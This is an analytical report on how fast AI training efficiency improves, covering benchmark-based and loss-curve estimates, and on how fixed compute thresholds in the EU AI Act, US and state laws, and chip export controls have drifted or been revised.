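Some estimates based on benchmarks are far higher than threefold a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) combined estimates of training compute with scores on an index of benchmarks for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. A weighted average of the slopes gave a 60-fold gain a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given level halved every two months. The median slope gave 16-fold, so the estimate depends heavily on which levels are chosen and how they are weighted.

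Part of the gap between 3-fold and 60-fold comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. For example, a laboratory might train a large model with 10^26 FLOP, and a second developer might use its output to train a small model with 10^24 FLOP that matches an older model trained with 10^25. Comparing the training compute of the small and older models gives a tenfold gain, although the small model could not have existed without the large one. A developer trying to surpass the best existing model has no stronger model to learn from, so gains can be much larger for developers catching up than for those at the frontier.

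Later training stages account for another part. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. At 14 points a year, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress. Reasoning models also do more computation each time they answer a question, and training budgets do not include that computation.

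Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much of the progress happens outside pretraining. It covers 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's capability score from its release date and the perplexity of its base model (the model after pretraining). At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (confidence interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on better prediction of text. This half includes distillation after pretraining, so it does not measure better training methods alone. The share may also differ for the leading closed models.

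Contaminated tests can inflate the figures further. If benchmark questions or close imitations end up in the training text, a model scores higher without being more capable. This affects models catching up to an earlier level of capability more than models at the frontier, because a level first reached a year ago is measured on benchmarks that have been public for at least that long.

However, large gains are possible without any of these effects on benchmark scores. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations. That is roughly half the pretraining compute of GPT-3, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. With ten times as much compute, the company then outperformed all publicly available base models on perplexity tests. The comparison with DeepSeek involves only pretraining,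 but it measures an advantage over one published recipe at one moment, so it cannot be turned into a yearly rate.

In *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress*, Byrnes (2026) is sceptical of the yearly rates in general and argues that similar figures of three- or fourfold a year describe quite different kinds of progress. Byrnes attributes most of the efficiency gain in the strict sense to the Transformer, and much of the progress since then to better data, distillation and new kinds of post-training. Some of that post-training produces abilities that older methods would not have reached with any realistic amount of compute, so a compute-equivalent gain has little meaning for those abilities. If Byrnes is right, even a correct historical rate is a poor basis for forecasts, because the Transformer was a single invention.

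### How laboratories may calculate their own gains

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 overview of the subject, notes that some gains grow with training compute, so an estimate made while budgets are rising may not apply once they stop rising. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small in the figures AI companies use internally.

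Davidson illustrates the point with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it estimates that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. Part of that gain may depend on the larger 2026 budget. To remove that part, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at a constant budget is 2.5-fold.

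The two results are fairly close because the baseline is only a year old and the budget has only tripled. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the first calculation and calls on the companies to publish the second.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In a November 2026 post by Pachocki, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. An internal series like this avoids some of the problems of published results, because one organisation makes all the measurements on the same text.

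Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later training. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss has since dropped below 0.8, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

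Cotra and Denain work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They and Cunningham fitted two lines to this series. The first falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year after that. The second line is based on only nine months of models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

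Converting a fall in loss into a factor of effective compute requires the irreducible loss for this text and the scaling exponent. OpenAI's series contains neither, so a sevenfold change in slope does not mean that methods improved seven times as fast. The table shows what the two slopes would imply about effective compute for a model with a loss of 0.9, using the exponents that Hoffmann's group and Gundlach's group found on other text and two guesses for the irreducible loss.

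| Irreducible loss | Exponent | Growth in effective compute at the old slope | At the new slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 1.3-fold a year | 7-fold a year |
| 0.3 | 0.093 | 1.5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 1.4-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 1.8-fold a year | 200-fold a year |

In every row, the old slope implies that effective compute less than doubled each year, although training compute alone has grown about fourfold a year for notable models. Either OpenAI's pretraining runs grew much more slowly than the industry's, or something else kept the measured loss from falling faster. Even in the most cautious row, the new slope is too steep for ordinary budget growth alone to explain.

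### Explanations for the break

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw offers an explanation that needs no lasting acceleration. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the internal name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its scaling problems, applied the accumulated research, and then trained on compute it had previously been unable to use. Large training runs usually take three to four months, so another could fit into the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

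The delay would explain both the flat stretch and the steep one. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or about 0.06 a year. If the delay is the main cause, this average should predict future losses better than either slope, and the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Alternatively, research may have sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. In that case the slope could stay steep or become steeper. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, so the company seems to expect that the largest effect of this kind is still to come.

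The break might also reflect the choice of test text, which is all code. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train on more code than older ones. Training on more code lowers the loss on code even if the model predicts other text no better. Ivanov's results make this less likely to be a major cause. In the 19 open models, perplexities on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and the choice among them hardly affected the results. But those models come from other developers, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from work on how much code to include.

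A change of tokenizer could have distorted the earlier part of the curve. OpenAI adopted a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by 11%, which would take GPT-4 from 0.91 to 1.01, even though the model predicts the text equally well. This could have hidden real progress between 2023 and 2025 and made the earlier slope too flat. It would not explain the fall since February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

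The training compute of each model would be the most useful additional data, and Raschka asks for the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis. In the first row of the table above, a fall from 0.90 to 0.78 takes 4.3 times as much effective compute. OpenAI could have achieved this between those two models by using 4.3 times as much training compute with the old methods, or by using the same compute with methods that were 4.3 times as efficient.

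That plot would separate the effect of larger budgets from that of better methods, but it would not show whether the better methods were new or had gone unused for two years. To show that, OpenAI would have to say when it developed the main improvements, or publish the results of small test runs from each year. If those runs improved steadily from 2023 to 2026, the delay explains the break, but if they also improved much faster in 2026, research has sped up. Losses on several kinds of text, measured per character instead of per token, would answer the questions about code and tokenizers.

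### Anthropic's curve and the capability indices

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December 2026, with a commentary (Kaplan, 2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The company's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than in OpenAI's series. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

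This supports the idea of a delay at OpenAI. If new research tools had sped up pretraining everywhere, the two curves should have bent by similar amounts at about the same time. If only one company had a backlog, its curve should show the sharper break. Anthropic's curve does bend somewhat, though, so a delay at OpenAI may not be the whole explanation.

METR's researchers found no matching break in capability scores in early 2026, in either the Epoch index or METR's own index. In a research note of 5 December, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason in many steps. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from this skill before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, which would leave the total pace about the same. METR presents this as a hypothesis,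 in a format that gets less review than its reports. Kaplan describes a similar pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning produced large gains in capability but almost no change in loss.

Trends in capability can also combine separate events at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the Epoch index in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and both accelerations may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, although many people attribute Anthropic's to AI agents that help with research. A line through the best model at each date follows whichever company is ahead, so it can make one company's change of method look like an industry-wide change.

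### Where the estimates clash with retraining

Neither published models nor loss curves can isolate the effect of an optimiser. The 2024 formula combines improvements over time in optimisers, architectures, data and tokenizers into its two productivity factors. The OpenAI series also includes the effect of budget size. If OpenAI had switched from AdamW to an optimiser 1.4 to 2 times as efficient, the assumptions in the table of slopes imply a single drop in loss of between 0.01 and 0.06. That drop could equal several years of the old trend or a few weeks of the new one, and the curve would not show whether it came from the optimiser or a better dataset.

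The effect of chips is equally hard to isolate. Estimates of efficiency per operation leave out chip speed, and shorter number formats only make methods look a little less efficient in them. A curve of loss against date includes the effect of faster chips, but combines it with the effects of more chips and longer training runs.

The overall rates can at least be compared with those from retraining. The rates in this table for Gundlach and colleagues spread their total gains evenly over ten years.

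| Estimate | Changes included | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | model and training recipe | 1.3 |
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | recipe and training text | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP | model and training recipe | 2.3 |
| Published models, 2012 to 2023 | everything that affects pretraining loss | 2.8 |
| Scher, 2023 to 2025 | also later training and distillation | 16 to 60 |

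Much of the spread between estimates comes from differences in what they include and in the size of the training budget. The 2.3-fold rate is well within the 2024 study's confidence interval.

The more fundamental disagreement is about what causes the gain. In the 2024 formula, the gain depends on the date and is equally large for small and large budgets. In the retraining experiments, most of the gain appears only as compute grows. It is hard to tell from published models which account is right, because the largest models are also the most recent, which makes the effects of year and scale difficult to separate.

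The two accounts fit the past about equally well but differ on what happens when a developer's budget stops growing. Under the 2024 formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss would keep halving every eight months. If the gains depend on scale, the developer would benefit only from new inventions, and progress would be much slower, perhaps closer to the 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year found in the small experiments.

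## What has happened to fixed thresholds in law

Compute thresholds for AI training have existed in law only since 2023, so the evidence on how well they last is limited to a few cases. Export controls have a longer record, because the United States has used fixed performance limits for computers and chips since the early 1990s.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that puts the model on the market must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission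 can restrict a model's access to the market and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

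Article 51(3) of the Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible reasons. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it drafts itself and that Parliament or the member states can block.

These two reasons can justify opposite changes to the threshold. The guidelines define high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the time. Cheaper computing is therefore a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies can afford to use 10^25 FLOP to train models that are well behind the best. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if they let some developers match the best models with less compute.

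So far the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on an update that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, includes that year's amendments to the Act but keeps the threshold at 10^25.

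### How the Commission counts operations

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them. Under them, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count.

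Under one of several exceptions that matter for training efficiency, developers need not count compute used for research that leads to better training techniques. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to develop a new optimiser, which then lets it train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^25. Only the 6 × 10^24 FLOP count, so the model stays below the threshold.

Distillation gets similar treatment, because the compute used to train the larger "parent" model does not count. Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens that include this text. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the text takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training takes 1.8 × 10^24, which brings the total to 2.6 × 10^24. This total excludes the parent's own training, which took more than ten times as much compute.

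Companies may estimate their total from the model's size and data or from the chips they used, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be within this margin even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25. An estimate from the chips depends on their peak speed, but the guidelines do not specify the number format for that peak. DeepSeek-V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining at 39% of the bfloat16 peak come to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakenly applying the 39% to the FP8 peak would double this estimate.

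The guidelines also set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that this threshold was ten times lower in the draft. Between the two versions, the Commission dropped several academic models from its list of examples because it considered them unrepresentative. Training methods hardly changed in those few months.

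Companies that modify someone else's model face a separate threshold. According to Slaughter and May, they take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If they cannot find out the original training compute and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek used about that much to train V3 from scratch, so an efficient developer could change a model a great deal without reaching the threshold.

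### The American thresholds of 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Department of Commerce about models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters with a peak of 10^20 operations a second, which could reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. The department was supposed to update these numbers regularly.

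President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). The revocation therefore removed the threshold before any released model was known to have crossed it, and technical change played no part in its removal.

A second federal threshold of 10^26 lasted four months. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued AI export rules that also covered the parameters of the most powerful closed models, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) calls "controlled models". The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rules, two days before companies had to start complying with most of them.

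California's first attempt at a threshold, SB 1047, also failed for political reasons when Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. From 2027, a new state body would have set the number of operations without a vote of the legislature, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts compute from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each year from 2027, a state department recommends changes to the definitions and the legislature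 decides whether to adopt them, so the annual update described by Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) is not automatic. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and also models distilled from them, as A&O Shearman explain. An amendment signed in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation clause and added California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor had negotiated these changes with lawmakers before the law took effect, so they were not a response to any failure in practice. But the distillation clause would have covered one of the main ways to build a capable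 model with little compute.

The cost test would have become less useful as chips improved. At $2 per GPU-hour and the efficiency of Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3, 10^26 FLOP costs $167 million. If a new chip did twice as many operations per dollar, the cost would fall to $83 million, and the original New York law would no longer have covered the model, even though training it took the same number of operations. The revenue test avoids this problem but exempts smaller companies from the main duties, however capable their models are.

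| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks | enforceable since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | report training and safety tests to the government | revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties | publish a safety framework, report incidents | in force |
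| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties | publish safety protocols, report incidents | takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

The American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. The difference hardly matters now because developers train in floating-point formats. If they moved to integer formats, the wording of the EU threshold would leave room for dispute over whether those operations count.

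### Two models on either side of the EU threshold

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 came out in July and December 2024, and both developers published enough detail for a good estimate of the compute. Epoch AI puts Llama at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 to 4.2 × 10^24, is well below it. The results in this table come from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The first row covers the models after pretraining, and the other rows cover the finished models.

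| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on varied text, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 73.3% | 75.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 24.5% | 42.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 predicted text about as well as Llama and did as well or better on the other tests, with roughly a tenth of the compute. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP can therefore separate two models of similar ability and put the stronger one on the unregulated side. DeepSeek-V3 was also about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o on many of these tests, and Epoch AI roughly estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. So the presumption did not cover a model that was arguably among the most advanced of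 its time, although the Commission could still designate it individually.

Comparing the pair doesn't show the effect of better optimisers, because both developers used AdamW. It also doesn't measure progress over time, because the two companies had different methods and data from the start. DeepSeek ran the tests itself. Its lead in mathematics comes partly from later training on the output of R1, its reasoning model, so the near-tie in text prediction is the better guide to pretraining efficiency.

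We can't tell from one pair how common such cases are, but Epoch AI's work suggests that this one is not unique. Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores when the developer does not publish enough information, and it tested this method on models whose compute it knew. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, and the EU threshold lies between the two figures. The method overestimated the compute of DeepSeek's earlier V2 by a factor of 4.6. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the Qwen result could be partly chance.

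### How many models have crossed the thresholds

Epoch AI's latest itemised list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP in training. Another 22 probably used less, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they reached that level. It rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. The list counts training runs, not the variants built on them. The Commission's approach is similar: it treats everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model.

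Far fewer models are known to have crossed 10^26. Two had done so by April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Epoch AI's list has Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. A later summary from Epoch AI adds Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. Published estimates therefore put three models above 10^26. The true number is almost certainly higher, because Epoch AI estimates that the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the leading companies publish little about their newest models.

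The EU threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models, as it was originally meant to. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk at the time. GPT-4, the leading model when legislators agreed on the number in 2023, used about twice the threshold in training compute. Grok 4 used 50 times the threshold, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. The main cause is growth in budgets, aided by cheaper chips. Better algorithms, by contrast, have kept some capable models, like DeepSeek-V3, below the threshold.

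Regulators also depend largely on what companies tell them. In November 2026, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Export limits on computers

In the 1990s, US export rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, counting a 64-bit operation in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half.

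From 1996, exporting a computer to a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia required an individual licence if the computer exceeded 7,000 MTOPS. The government raised the limit to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years, or 73% a year. Manufacturers lobbied hard for these increases, but they had a strong case because ordinary business machines kept overtaking the limits. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to fall under the export rules.

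Raising the limit did not solve every problem, because a limit on each machine did little to stop buyers from linking many small computers into a cluster. In 2006 the government replaced the metric with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector processor with a peak of one trillion operations per second was above the limit, at 0.9, while a non-vector processor with the same peak was well below it, at 0.3. The government has since raised this limit several times too.

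The MTOPS limits are the clearest case of thresholds that failed because technology changed. They came to cover too much, as faster chips pushed ordinary computers over the limit. They are only a partial precedent for training thresholds, which can fail in two ways. A training threshold can also come to cover too much as large runs become cheaper, but it can cover too little as algorithms improve, and raising the threshold makes the undercoverage worse.

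### Export limits on AI chips

The chip controls of October 2022 show how quickly designers can adapt to a published metric. The rule required a licence to export a chip to China if it met two conditions. Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's A100 met both, because its speed multiplied by bits was 312 × 16 = 4,992 and its links carried exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

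NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but had slower links between chips, at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the faster H100. DeepSeek still trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, though their slower links influenced the model's design.

In October 2023 the US government dropped the condition on links and made the arithmetic measure, now called total processing performance, the main test. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or above. A second test covered smaller chips with a high performance density, which is total processing performance divided by chip area in square millimetres. The new rules stopped sales of the A800 and H800.

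NVIDIA then designed the H20, which falls just under the new limits. Its peak of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a total processing performance of 2,368, and its performance density is about 2.9. The density limit was 3.2 for chips with a total processing performance below 2,400. At 2,400 the limit fell to 1.6, which would have brought the H20 under the controls. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster, at about 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Memory speed matters greatly when a model generates text, so the H20's total processing performance greatly understates its usefulness for that purpose.

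Policy then changed several times. In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20 as well, this time because of its memory and link speeds. In July it said it would grant them. In December President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. A January 2026 rule kept the licence requirement but replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800.

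Technical change therefore explains the first revisions, in which the government responded to chips designed to fit under its limits. The change of January 2026 happened because the administration had become more willing to sell the H200, which was as powerful as before.

### Bit width in the two kinds of rule

The chip metric, total processing performance, multiplies every operation by its number of bits, while training thresholds count all operations equally. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and its total processing performance is about 15,800 either way. But a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits and keeps the chips equally busy reaches a training threshold in half the time. The Commission's guidelines state that precision does not affect the count.

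Counting all operations equally slightly overstates the compute of training runs in short number formats, but weighting by bit width would understate it much more. Nemotron 3 Ultra's 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly in 4 bits, were equivalent to about 4.8 × 10^24 in bfloat16. If each operation counted as a quarter of a 16-bit operation, the total would be 1.65 × 10^24. Weighting by bit width makes more sense for chips, where it prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the limit by quoting speed in a different format.

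### Technical and political causes

The American training thresholds that no longer exist ended for political reasons. The 2023 executive order and the export rule on model parameters ended after a change of government, and negotiators dropped New York's distillation clause. California's and New York's remaining thresholds are too recent to have failed. Technical change overtook the MTOPS limits and the first two versions of the chip controls, and the government revised them within months or a few years. These revisions were quick because an agency or the president could change the numbers without a new law, and because anyone could see that a new product was above or just below a limit.

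Technical change and larger budgets have made the EU threshold out of date. The Commission has the legal power to amend it but had not done so by mid-2026. A model below the threshold is also much harder to spot than a chip just under an export limit. DeepSeek-V3 became a well-known example only because its developer published the model's size, the amount of training data and the GPU-hours.

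## How far a fixed threshold drifts, and proposed repairs

Suppose that a capability K takes C₀ operations of training when lawmakers set a threshold. If training methods become g times as efficient each year, and developers also adopt one invention that brings a single m-fold gain, then after t years the same capability takes

C(t) = C₀ / (g^t × m)

The table applies this to a capability that at first took 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. A yearly gain of 1.6× is close to what Patel and Han found by retraining small models, and 3× is the usual estimate from statistics on published models. A gain of 10× is below Scher's estimates for developers catching up with older models. Steps of 1.4× and 2× are the ends of the range that most experiments found for Muon and similar optimisers.

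| Yearly gain | Years | No step | 1.4-fold step | Twofold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 1.6 | 3 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 5.0 × 10^21 |

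EU legislators agreed on their threshold in 2023, so the three-year rows describe the end of 2026. By then, even without a one-off improvement, reaching K could take anywhere from a quarter to a thousandth of the original operations. A new optimiser would at most halve the operations needed, so uncertainty about the yearly rate of improvement matters far more than uncertainty about the optimiser.

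If the ordinary trend is a threefold gain each year, it takes log 1.4 / log 3 = 0.31 years, or about four months, to deliver a 1.4-fold improvement, and about eight months to deliver a twofold one. At 1.6-fold a year, the same improvements take nine and eighteen months. A better optimiser therefore matters more to a threshold when progress is otherwise slow. The statistics on published models already include past gains from optimisers, so a forecaster should add a separate step only for an invention that goes beyond the usual improvements.

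### Two opposite failures

At $2 per GPU-hour and Llama 3.1's training efficiency, 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million. If the computing a dollar buys grows 1.65-fold a year, the same operations will cost $3.7 million three years later. If training methods also improve threefold a year, a developer will then need only 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to reach K, which would cost about $140,000 if the gains from chips and methods multiplied in full. By then, the threshold will cover ordinary models but miss new ones that reach a once-notable capability with less compute.

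A regulator who wants to keep covering K would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23. One who wants to cover only models close to the leaders would have to raise it in line with the largest budgets, to 6.9 × 10^26 after three years if those budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. The second threshold is almost 1,900 times the first, so no single threshold can serve both purposes.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability, and the performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money. The companies with the largest budgets can therefore stay ahead and reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

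Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower trains with 10^24. If both improve their methods threefold a year, the follower matches the leader's first model after 4.2 years. If both budgets also grow fourfold a year, it takes 1.9 years. In either case, the leader's newest model still uses 100 times as much effective compute as the follower's. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that leaders should test for dangers and share what they find, and that governments should use the delay to prepare defences. However, the lead offers little protection if an attacker needs only a certain absolute level of capability.

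### Forecasts of how many models cross the line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each of several thresholds. They started from the total compute available for AI and assumed that it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed estimate of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of the compute to training released models, and for the next two years, 30%. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

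| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of regulated models could be lower than these figures, because some companies will not offer their models in Europe and some models, such as video generators, may not count as general-purpose. It could also be higher, because companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

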